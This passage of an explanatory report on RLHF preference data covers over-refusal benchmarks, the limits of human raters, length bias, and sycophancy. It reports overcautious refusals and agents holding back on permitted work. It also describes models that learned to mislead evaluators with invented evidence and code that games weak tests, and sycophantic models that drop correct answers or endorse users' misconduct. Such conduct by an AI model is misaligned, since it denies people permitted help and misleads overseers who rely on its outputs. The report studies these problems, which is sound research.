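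If the ideal refusal scores 2.0 and the judgmental one scores 1.6, the loss is 0.6. The loss falls to zero once the better answer leads by a full point. Each kind of response has only about 20 weights, so an ordinary laptop can fit them in minutes.

People still wrote the policy and the rules, and the researchers labelled 518 answers by hand to refine the grader's instructions. The grader also has to be capable. The largest one they tried judged the statements correctly 93.6% of the time on average, and the smallest only 43.8%. But if the model refuses a harmless request during training, the rules penalise the refusal directly, even if no one thought to include one like it in a dataset.

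Researchers on the team then judged the answers of three large models without knowing which model had written which:

| Training | Answers free of unsafe content | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% |
| With rules | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Mu and colleagues combine the two columns in an F1 score, a kind of average that treats both errors as equally serious. The rules score 97.1 and the human ratings 91.7. But on the figures in those columns, the human ratings are better for anyone who considers one percentage point of unsafe answers worse than about 4.5 points of needless refusals. On the researchers' automated test, the threshold is only about 2, though that test used the same yes/no statements as the training.

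The two methods can also be combined. In a medium-sized model, adding the rules to the reward model trained on human safety ratings reduced needless refusals by 16 percentage points. The researchers expect rules to be harder to apply to subjective tasks, such as judging an essay.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

Rule-based rewards still use the request to decide whether the model should refuse. Yuan and colleagues, also at OpenAI, proposed **safe-completions**, in which training rewards the most helpful answer that stays within the safety policy. Under OpenAI's earlier policy on wrongdoing, the model had to refuse any request that sought advice on wrongdoing or closely resembled such a request. The revised policy is based on whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier, so the model may give a broad overview of how car thieves work but not detailed instructions.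 The model should still refuse a user who makes a harmful intent plain, such as someone who says he wants to blow up a building, even if the information he wants is otherwise allowed.

In training, one reward model scores the safety of an answer from 0 to 1 and another scores its helpfulness from 0 to 1. The reward is

reward = helpfulness × safety

An answer can earn a high helpfulness score by doing what the user asked, or by explaining why it can't and offering useful alternatives. In an invented scoring of the pyrotechnics question, full technical details might get 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might get 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1. An answer that withholds the values but points to fire-safety standards and licensed professionals might get 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. Training therefore favors this answer over a bare refusal. But a fully helpful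 answer that breaks the safety policy slightly, with a safety score of 0.7, would earn 0.7 and beat all three, so the outcome depends heavily on how severely the safety model marks small violations.

Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in the method of safety training, and tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The safe-completion version was safer on prompts with both innocent and harmful uses and about as safe on the rest. Its safe answers to malicious prompts scored more than one point higher for helpfulness, on a four-point scale, than the other version's. Part of that gain arose because the scale gives a flat refusal the lowest mark.

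The human evaluation is better evidence because reviewers chose the more helpful answer without seeing OpenAI's policy. Across 2,000 prompts, mostly about illegal activity, they found the safe-completion version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained version more helpful in 30%. The rest were ties. They rated 90% of the safe-completion version's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained version's.

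OpenAI used the method in GPT-5. On the ChatGPT prompts, GPT-5 Thinking was 9 percentage points safer than o3 on requests that could serve harmless or harmful purposes, and 10 points safer on malicious requests. The two models differ in many other ways, so the method may not explain the whole difference. GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers were also milder: on prompts related to biological weapons, 14.7% of them could cause moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

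### Needless refusals in 2026

Older tests of over-refusal no longer distinguish well between models. In *XSTest*, for example, a model has to recognise that "How can I kill a Python process?" is about software. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) ran six models on several over-refusal tests and found the older ones close to saturated.

Newer tests still find many needless refusals, at least in specialised subjects. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave a range of models the same biology prompts, and their overall refusal rates ranged from 0.6% to 94.9%. Three models refused more than half of the prompts written as legitimate research requests. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of these but only 51.9% of the borderline ones, the opposite of what we would expect if it were responding to risk. In *AOR-Bench* (2026), which tests models that take spoken requests, Qwen3-Omni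 refused 48.8% of the harmless ones. Models refused less often when they also received a written description of the background sounds, so some of these refusals came from misunderstanding the situation.

Caution can also stop a model from acting. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) gives AI agents workplace situations in which they should either proceed or hold back. The agents held back in 28.1% of the cases where they should have proceeded, but proceeded in only 1.0% of the cases where they should have held back.

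These rates depend partly on what counts as a refusal. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* counts any answer that suggests alternatives without answering the question, though safe-completion training encourages such answers to dangerous requests. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a five-step scale. Declining the exact request but offering a useful alternative is at step 2, while scolding the user, or refusing safe requests close to the one asked, is at step 5.

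Some refusals probably have little to do with ratings. In *GlobeBench* (2026), a test of how well models can simulate environments in text, four Claude models refused between 41% and 80% of the items. Nearly all of these refusals cited a restriction on cyber content, and only 24 of the 3,696 refusals included any partial text. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that Fable 5 refused almost every case in a test of rare-disease diagnosis, each time returning no text. The three other models tested refused none. This pattern suggests that a separate filter blocked the requests before the model could answer. If so, better preference data would not remove the refusals.

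## Factuality and task completion: what a rater cannot judge by reading

Factuality, the truth of an answer's claims, depends on facts outside the answer. A rater can usually tell by reading an answer whether it lectures the user or explains how to hurt someone, but however closely she reads, she can't confirm that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin.

Task completion is sometimes easier to judge than factuality, because the rater can see both the request and the answer. Anyone can count the lines of a sonnet, for example. Checking a program can be harder. Suppose the user on warfarin, who takes a tablet every evening, asks for a short program that prints the date of her next dose. The policy writes a tidy program that adds one to the day of the month. It correctly prints 11 May when run on 10 May, but prints 32 May when run on 31 May. Like the warm reassurance about ibuprofen, this program looks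 right but is wrong, and a rater needs time or expertise to find the error.

Lambert's argument that judging is easier than writing works best when the rater can see the difference between two answers by reading them. Otherwise, the rater has to check the answers.

### Recalling, searching, testing, asking and guessing

The easiest way for a rater to check a claim is from memory. A nurse who rates the warfarin answers may already know about the risk of bleeding. But a false belief feels just like knowledge, so a rater who has taken ibuprofen for years without harm may reject the warning and see no reason to look it up.

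Searching takes a minute or two for one drug interaction and much longer for an answer with twenty claims. Links help only if the rater opens and reads them. The Indian Express' *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* describes a test by the start-up Oumi of the AI-written answers at the top of Google's search results. In February 2026, 91% of the answers to 4,326 searches were accurate, but Oumi found that more than half of the accurate ones linked to pages that did not fully support them. A rater who treated a link as proof would have approved some of these answers for the wrong reason, and a rater who opened the link might have marked a true answer down. Oumi's figures are also open to doubt, since it used an AI system to check the answers and Google objected that the answer key contained errors.

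If the answer is a program, the rater can run it, but this only shows whether it works for the cases she tries. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that experienced Python programmers typically wrote 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. A rater who tests the tablet program with two ordinary dates will approve it.

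The rater could also ask an expert. A pharmacist could answer the ibuprofen question in seconds, but someone has to find and pay the pharmacist, then wait for a reply. Most rating platforms are built for one person working alone through a queue.

Otherwise the rater guesses, probably based on how fluent, detailed and confident the two answers are.

A guess is also far cheaper than a thorough check. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), experienced programmers took a median of about fifty minutes to review a coding answer. At that pace, one review for each of the 33,000 prompts behind Ouyang and colleagues' reward model would take 27,500 hours and cost $550,000 at $20 an hour, which is more than the whole price of the small data contract Lambert describes. At three minutes per prompt, the reviews would cost $33,000.

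### What the job allows

Raters often have little say in which of these methods they use. In 2023, six Google contract workers told Bloomberg that they had to assess answers from the company's chatbot, then called Bard, on subjects from medication doses to state laws without specific expertise. Some deadlines for auditing an answer were as short as three minutes, according to the Bloomberg report as quoted by OSNews. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* reports pay as low as $14 an hour. In three minutes, a rater can look up one drug interaction if they suspect there is one, but can't check a page of claims.

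Raters for Gemini could at first skip a prompt if they lacked the expertise to judge it. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* summarises a December 2024 TechCrunch report on how this changed at GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm that employs some of the raters. New guidance told them not to skip prompts that needed specialised knowledge, but to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and note that the subject was outside their field. One contractor replied that they had thought the point of skipping was to pass the task to someone better.

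Google answered that raters also judge style and format, and that their ratings do not directly affect its algorithms but are used in aggregate to measure how well its systems work. It is reasonable to ask someone with no medical training whether an answer about warfarin is well laid out. But if someone later reduces that rating to a preference for one answer, the note about expertise helps only if the developers keep it and use it. Even if the ratings don't train Google's systems directly, mistakes in them could make a worse model look better.

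The number of people who work under such rules isn't public, but The Nation (2025) published an estimate that Google may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers through seven to ten contractors.

### Confident wording hides errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo measured what raters miss under fairly good conditions. They hired crowdworkers with perfect approval records to judge news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, mostly written by language models. One group rated 900 texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Another group marked the same texts for ten kinds of error.

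Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most. Factual errors and misreporting something in the prompt lowered it much less. Raters also agreed less about factual errors than about refusals (0.64 against 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement), probably because they can spot a refusal by reading the answer but have to look up a fact.

Some of the texts were decoys that answered a different prompt. The instructions told raters to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request, so an accurate recipe should have counted as factual even if the question was about mending a bicycle. Raters still marked the decoys as less factual. Hosking and colleagues suspect that a rater's first impression of an answer affects every mark they give it. If so, separate marks for factuality and tone are less independent than they look.

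In their main experiment, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to tell the models to answer either authoritatively and persuasively or cautiously and uncertainly, as if unfamiliar with the topic. Raters marked 1,500 answers in various styles for errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 themselves. The table gives the share of answers with a factual error.

| Style of answer | Errors marked by raters | Errors found by the researchers |
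|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive answers had the most factual errors, but raters marked the fewest in them. If the counts are taken at face value, raters marked more than half as many errors in cautious answers as the researchers did, but less than a tenth as many in assertive ones. Complicated language had no such effect on the number of errors raters marked.

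The exact figures are uncertain. The researchers' sample covered five styles, so each percentage comes from about 60 answers, and they concede that they were not strictly unbiased judges. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be false. But raters missed most errors even in answers written with no special instruction, and a few misjudged answers couldn't account for a gap of 16 percentage points.

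The raters were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. But they earned 60p for each pair of answers, and their median pay was more than £13 an hour, so a typical rater must have spent less than three minutes on a pair. In that time the rater had to read the prompt and both answers and look for at least seven kinds of error in each answer, so many raters probably didn't search at all.

Raters who went through the list of errors first gave overall marks that followed the errors somewhat more closely than the marks of raters who never saw the list. A project that wants factual accuracy to influence the final choice can therefore ask about it beforehand, with little extra work. This wouldn't help with errors that the rater can't recognise.

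### From confident answers to overconfident models

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. If it gives 100 answers with 90% confidence in each, about 90 should be right. If only 60 are, it is overconfident by 30 percentage points.

Preference pairs can teach overconfidence even if no rater means to reward it. In a hypothetical set of 100 pairs, each has a true answer in cautious words and a false one in confident words, and raters choose the confident answer unless they notice that it is false. If they notice in 10 of the pairs, the false answer wins the other 90. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model then fits the data best by scoring the false answer 2.2 points above the true one. If raters notice the error in 60 of the pairs, the true answer scores 0.4 points higher. Under these assumptions, training favours the truth only if raters catch more than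 half of the errors.

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) reports that the reward models used in PPO tend to give higher scores to answers that state high confidence, whatever their quality. RLHF in turn made models more inclined to express confidence that their accuracy didn't justify. The researchers tried adding explicit confidence scores to the reward model's training data, so that it could learn when high confidence was appropriate. They also tried a second method, which didn't change the reward model but adjusted each reward during PPO according to how far it differed from a running average of past rewards. Both methods reduced calibration error while performance stayed close to that of standard PPO, so the extra confidence had apparently not been making the models any better at their tasks.

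Hosking and colleagues found a similar pattern in finished models, though their evidence is weaker. Assertive answers tended to get higher quality ratings (a correlation of 0.68), which could mean that raters reward assertiveness or that better answers are justifiably more assertive. Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, was more assertive than the other models at the same rated quality. Cohere's Command 52B was the least assertive for its quality, although Cohere had also fine-tuned the Command models on preference scores, without the reinforcement-learning stage. The models differed in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that RLHF was responsible, but it does show that an answer can score well without sounding so sure.

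### When training makes errors harder to find

Confident wording makes an error easier to overlook. Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF can also make errors harder to find when people check for them. They trained two small language models with PPO and had people judge answers from before and after the training without knowing which were which.

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, but passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), far more than most people can read in that time. The correct answers came from groups of three to five people who had read the passage without a time limit.

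In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. The researchers then checked each program against an average of 34 tests. Evaluators in both tasks earned more for correct verdicts.

A badly chosen reward would make the result trivial. For the reading task, the researchers trained one reward model on careful, untimed human judgments of similar arguments, and another on votes from the comparison site Arena. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This reward imitated how evaluators had checked programs in the pilot study.

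| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | All verdicts that were mistaken, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, untimed human judgments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, Arena votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

People approved the trained models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. In the first reading experiment, evaluators choosing between two options ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

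Wen and colleagues found that neither reduced effort nor a few gullible evaluators explained the effect. In the reading task, evaluators used the full three minutes both before and after the model was trained. In the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the experiment, made more mistakes after the training. When the researchers trained a model on actual correctness instead, it gave more correct answers, and its wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the problem.

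Before training, the reading model sometimes defended one option and ended up arguing for the other, which evaluators easily caught. After training, its wrong arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more plausible. In one case it made up economic statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The trained programming model wrote tangled programs with fewer functions, so evaluators struggled to follow the logic and had to rely on tests. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, although that model's programs often failed the evaluator's first test.

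The programming result is partly a consequence of the design, since a model rewarded for passing two simple tests will learn to pass simple tests. But the evaluators made up their own tests on the spot, and these had not been used in training, so the model had learned something general about the tests people write. The result with the Arena votes is more worrying because developers do train on such data.

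Both models had about 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the time limits were tight. People with an hour for each answer would presumably have made fewer mistakes, but most raters don't get an hour, and some of Bard's raters had the same three minutes as the evaluators in the reading task.

### Fifty minutes for each answer

The programmers in McAleese and colleagues' experiment had much better conditions. They came from the pool of contractors whose ratings OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, and typically had five years of Python experience. They could run the code, consult manuals and decline a task, but they still missed many bugs.

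The researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into answers from ChatGPT and describe each one, so they knew what reviewers should find. Other contractors then reviewed the code, as did ordinary ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a model OpenAI had trained with RLHF to point out errors. Both models caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did, despite a loosely enforced rule that an AI critic had to miss each new bug in at least one of three attempts. McAleese and colleagues attributed the contractors' results mainly to shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge (of particular Python libraries, for example), and then to the difficulty of the bugs.

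The researchers also gave some contractors CriticGPT's comments as a first draft, which they could edit. For this comparison they used errors that ChatGPT had made by itself and that a rater had already spotted. They judged the reviews by preference rather than by bug count. Other contractors preferred reviews written with CriticGPT's help to those written without it in 60.4% of cases. The assisted reviews were also more complete than the unassisted ones. They were no more complete than CriticGPT's own reviews, since CriticGPT found most of the errors and contractors only occasionally added comments. But they contained fewer invented problems, because contractors often deleted CriticGPT's comments.

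CriticGPT also found mistakes in finished training data, most of it unrelated to code. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT answers that a rater had called flawless. When it flagged a problem and a second person reviewed the answer with its comments, that person agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without CriticGPT, second raters gave similarly low ratings to 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged.

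In a separate experiment, however, the critic made no significant difference when contractors had twenty minutes to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a hard competition problem and couldn't run the code. The researchers had generated many solutions to find pairs that were hard to tell apart, and the critic couldn't spot the bugs in a single attempt. AI critics may also introduce consistent errors of their own, so whether they work as a routine remedy for bad ratings is a separate question.

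### Stronger models and larger tasks

The code in those experiments was short, usually a single block in a chat. By late 2025, coding models were proposing more changes to large projects than anyone could review thoroughly. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI describe a successor to CriticGPT in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025). They say CriticGPT was made for simpler tasks and was unsuitable for practical use.

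AI reviewers also did poorly by reading alone. When GPT-5 saw only the changed lines of code, it found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. It caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it could look through the whole project and run the code. A human rater who sees one answer in a browser window and cannot run it in its proper setting is in much the same position as the model that saw only the changed lines.

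False alarms matter because someone has to check them. Trębacz and colleagues treat a reviewer's comment as worth making if its expected value is positive:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a correct comment saves 30 minutes, checking any comment takes 5, and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment with a 60% chance of being right then saves an average of 18 − 5 − 4 = 9 minutes. With a 25% chance, it loses an average of 5 minutes (7.5 − 5 − 7.5 = −5). A rating project could use the same calculation to decide which claims to check. In the ibuprofen question, a mistake could cause a serious bleed, so even a slight suspicion justifies spending five minutes with a drug reference.

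Trębacz and colleagues argue that checking code can still take less computation than writing it, because a reviewer needs to find only one way a program fails. In their tests, a reviewer with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code caught a large share of the known serious problems. But it found fewer of them in code written by a model than in code written by people, and reducing its computation lowered its performance more on the model's code. Because the tests included only known problems, they can't measure how many problems people had missed.

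In everyday use, authors made changes after 46% of the reviewer's comments on code written entirely by OpenAI's coding model, Codex, and after 53% of its comments on code written by people. OpenAI takes this as a sign that the reviewer remains similarly effective on both. All these figures come from OpenAI, and a change to the code doesn't prove that the comment was right.

### Would experts solve the problem?

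Hiring raters who know the subject helps, but expertise is narrower than a job title suggests. A pharmacist wouldn't be misled by the warm answer, and Hosking and colleagues found much more by checking carefully than their raters did. But McAleese and colleagues' contractors didn't know every Python library even after five years of using the language, and a hospital pharmacist may know little about tax law or heart surgery. Experts also need as much time to check an answer as anyone else, unless they already know it.

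Qualified people also sometimes disagree, even about questions that have a right answer. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, two evaluators' verdicts on the same program had a correlation of 0.63. A program either passes all its tests or doesn't, so much of the disagreement must have been error.

Raters can also disagree when everything they need is on the screen. *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* (2022) reports a study in which people compared summaries with the original text, after a qualifying test of three real tasks. The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Alpha was 0.53 on whether a summary contained any factual error, but only 0.19 on whether it distorted something in the original, as opposed to adding something new. The raters were not specialists, but expertise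 in the subject might not have helped them much, because the task called for close reading rather than special knowledge.

Experts agree more when the question is specific. McAleese and colleagues' contractors often disagreed about which of two reviews was better overall. They agreed more on whether a review mentioned a particular bug, and their overall preferences also matched more often when they had a description of the bug. Similarly, two pharmacists will probably agree that an answer should warn about bleeding, but may disagree about whether it should recommend another painkiller or send the user back to her clinic.

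HealthBench (2025) is OpenAI's test of medical answers. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians who had worked in 60 countries helped develop it, and physicians wrote the rubrics for its 5,000 health conversations. A grader without a medical degree can then check an answer against criteria as specific as "warns about bleeding". This saves experts time, because one set of criteria can be used for every answer to the same question. But a physician can't anticipate every false claim a model might make.

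A few expert checks can also make a model look more reliable than it is. A physician who reads one good answer about warfarin learns little about what the model will write the next time someone asks. On HealthBench, leading models doubled their average scores within a year, yet performance fell by a third in the worst case, and the models remained unreliable in emergencies and when they needed to ask for missing information.

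## Tone ratings: length, warmth and flattery

Tone is the manner of an answer, as distinct from its content. "Ibuprofen with warfarin can cause serious bleeding" and "I'm sorry about your knee, but please don't take ibuprofen with warfarin, because it can cause serious bleeding" give the same warning in different tones. The warm and curt answers in the earlier rating example also differ in tone, but they give opposite advice, so a rater's choice between them doesn't show which tone she prefers.

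In most real pairs, the answers differ in both style and content, because the policy writes each one from scratch. A longer answer has room for more facts, and a friendly one is more likely to agree with the user, because contradicting someone feels unfriendly. To judge tone alone, a rater would have to imagine each answer rewritten in the other's style, which few people do in a three-minute task.

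### Length and lists

Much of the apparent improvement from early RLHF came from making answers longer. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO on three sets of preferences. They grouped the answers by length into bins 20 tokens wide and compared reward-model scores before and after training within each bin, where length could explain almost none of the gain. On WebGPT, a set of human choices between long answers to questions, the average score rose by 0.82 points overall but by only 0.02 within bins.

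| Source of the preferences | Average length in tokens, before → after | Share of the gain not due to length | Wins against the starting model | Wins when trained on length alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, human raters | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack Exchange, users' upvotes | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD, synthetic preferences | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The 2% is rough, because few WebGPT answers from before and after training were similar in length. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the answers shorter, the share was 15%.

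For the last column, the researchers replaced the reward model with a formula that measures only length:

reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|

Singhal and colleagues trained models on a formula that scores answers by length. With a target of 156 tokens, an answer of 156 tokens earns 1, and answers of 78 or 234 tokens earn 0.5. These models won about as often as models trained on a real reward model. The judges were language models imitating human raters, and they may favour long answers. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the longest of eight answers from the starting WebGPT model won only 48% of the time, although these answers were longer than those of the model trained on length (141 tokens against 118). The researchers suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the model trained on length had to fill the extra space with description.

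WebGPT's raters slightly preferred longer answers, choosing them in 55.7% of pairs. If length were the only difference between two answers, the Bradley-Terry formula would match that figure by scoring the longer one just 0.23 points higher. Yet the reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.72, apparently because the model had learned little else. When the researchers balanced the data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Balancing worked much better on the Stack Exchange data, where the trained model's answers shrank to 148 tokens and the simulated judges preferred them to the ordinary PPO model's 57% of the time.

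In *Lecture 9* of his course, Lambert says that average users prefer long answers because they find them more thorough, helpful and trustworthy. He also describes how Meta tuned a model to this preference. In April 2025, the company entered a special version of Llama 4 on Arena. It wrote long, enthusiastic answers full of emojis and reached second place. The version Meta later released ranked far lower.

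In all these cases, the longer answers may also have been better in other ways. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried to separate manner from content by altering the length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness of answers. For each feature, a language model rewrote 100 answers to exaggerate it, then rewrote the results to remove it, so that both versions in a pair had been rewritten by the model. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority's choices with those of four reward models and three general language models acting as judges.

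The models preferred the version with lists 89.5% of the time and the wordier version 60.1% of the time. People liked lists too, and the reward models agreed with them more on lists than on any other feature. On jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the majority of people in more than half of the pairs. A vague answer might say that exercise "supports health", while a specific one might say that it reduces fat around the organs. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters penalise vague statements less because they are harder to prove false, which would mean that vagueness protects an answer from being marked down, much as confident wording does.

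The reward models' training data contained weaker forms of some of these preferences. When only one answer in a pair used a list, it was preferred 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. Averaged over the five features, the exaggerated answers had a slightly negative correlation with people's choices (−0.12) but a positive one with the reward models' (0.36).

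### Flattery in the preference data

Sycophancy can change the content of an answer as well as its tone. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues asked five assistants factual questions and then objected, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. In another test, suggesting a wrong answer lowered an assistant's accuracy by up to 27%, even though the user said he was really not sure.

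To find out whether human ratings encourage this, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness data that Bai and colleagues had collected at Anthropic. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. Each feature φ was +1, −1 or 0, depending on which answer had more of it. The researchers then fitted a weight α for each feature:

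P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

This simple formula predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs it had not been fitted to, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed the probability that an answer was chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, though not always the strongest, and truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. A change from 50% to 56% corresponds to a weight of 0.24. If truthfulness and agreement both had that weight, a false answer that matched the user's beliefs would score the same on these two features as a true answer that contradicted them, and the other features would decide between them. The analysis depends on GPT-4 recognising truthful answers, which is a weakness because careful people often fail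 to do so.

To test such conflicts directly, the researchers also collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. A model wrote thousands of answers agreeing with the user, and a reward model picked the most convincing. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored these flattering answers above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that also explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the flattering answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the flattering answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

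The 95% figure overstates the effect of flattery, because the bare corrections lost partly for lack of detail. The 45% figure is better evidence, although the researchers had selected the flattering answers for their persuasiveness. Crowdworkers who compared the flattering answers with the explained corrections usually chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconceptions were harder. They had no internet access, so those who chose the flattering answer may have been convinced by a bad argument rather than pleased by the agreement.

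A reward model that sometimes prefers flattery can still reduce it overall. When Sharma and colleagues used the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers were less likely to adopt the user's mistakes than randomly chosen ones. But they were more sycophantic than the answers the same reward model picked when its prompt included a request for the truth.

Later work supports linking sycophancy to post-training, though not to ratings in particular. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. Models that had only been pre-trained rarely dropped an answer when the user objected, while every post-trained version dropped answers to some extent. Fine-tuning on example answers could be partly responsible. The researchers also found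 a second kind of sycophancy with a different origin.

### Whether the rater is the person flattered

Sharma and colleagues expected the crowdworkers in their experiment to be more reliable because they were judging answers to someone else's mistake. The researcher John Schulman, quoted in Lambert's *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025), thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answers. Bai and colleagues collected their data this way.

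The people in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study also rated answers to other people's questions. They chose the flattering version only about half the time, showing no preference for it on average. The reward models chose it about as often, but disagreed with the human majority in about 41% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected if both had chosen at random. The general language models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose the flattering version 75% to 85% of the time. Newer models have since replaced them, but the result is a reason to doubt that developers can remove flattery by replacing raters with AI graders.

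People seem to like flattery more when it concerns them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied approval of a user's actions, rather than agreement about facts, in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts where the community had said yes. Eleven leading models approved of the poster's behaviour in 51% of these cases on average. In an example that The Decoder reports, someone had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply explained that visitors were meant to take their rubbish home, whereas GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable" and said the lack of bins was regrettable.

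Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a single reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or a non-sycophantic one. After the live chat, those with the sycophantic model felt about 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. An exploratory analysis in the 2025 preprint of the same title suggests that people were less willing to apologise partly because the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view.

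These studies differ too much to prove Schulman right, since Cheng and colleagues' participants judged advice about relationships and Bharadwaj and colleagues' mostly read praise for an opinion. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) count five main ways in which researchers define and measure sycophancy, and criticize the research for leaving out how people perceive it. Still, anyone collecting ratings from users should expect them to approve of flattery more than outside raters would. The thumbs-up signal in ChatGPT's withdrawn update of April 2025 came from users rating replies to their own messages.

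Cheng and colleagues also tested flattery separately from warmth. In one experiment, half of the sycophantic replies and half of the non-sycophantic ones were warm and human-sounding, and the rest were neutral and machine-like. The style made no significant difference to how right people felt they were or how willing they were to make amends. Raters told to penalise gushing language would therefore miss a neutral reply that approves of bad behaviour.

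### What happens when developers train for warmth

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, found that training a language model for warmth can also change what it tells people. They took real conversations with chatbots and had the chatbots' replies rewritten in a warmer style, aiming to keep the content the same. Their 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, gives the size of the dataset as 3,667 pairs of messages. They fine-tuned five models on it, including GPT-4o, and tested them on factual and medical questions.

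Errors rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points, from starting rates between 4% and 35%. On medical questions they rose by 8.6 points. The gap between the warm models and the originals was wider in two situations:

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 points |
| An expression of sadness | 11.9 points |
| A false belief about the answer | 11 points |

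In an example on the Oxford Internet Institute's page about the study (2026), someone asks whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models answer that this is a hoax, but a warm model calls coughing "an interesting response" and describes its effects as fascinating.

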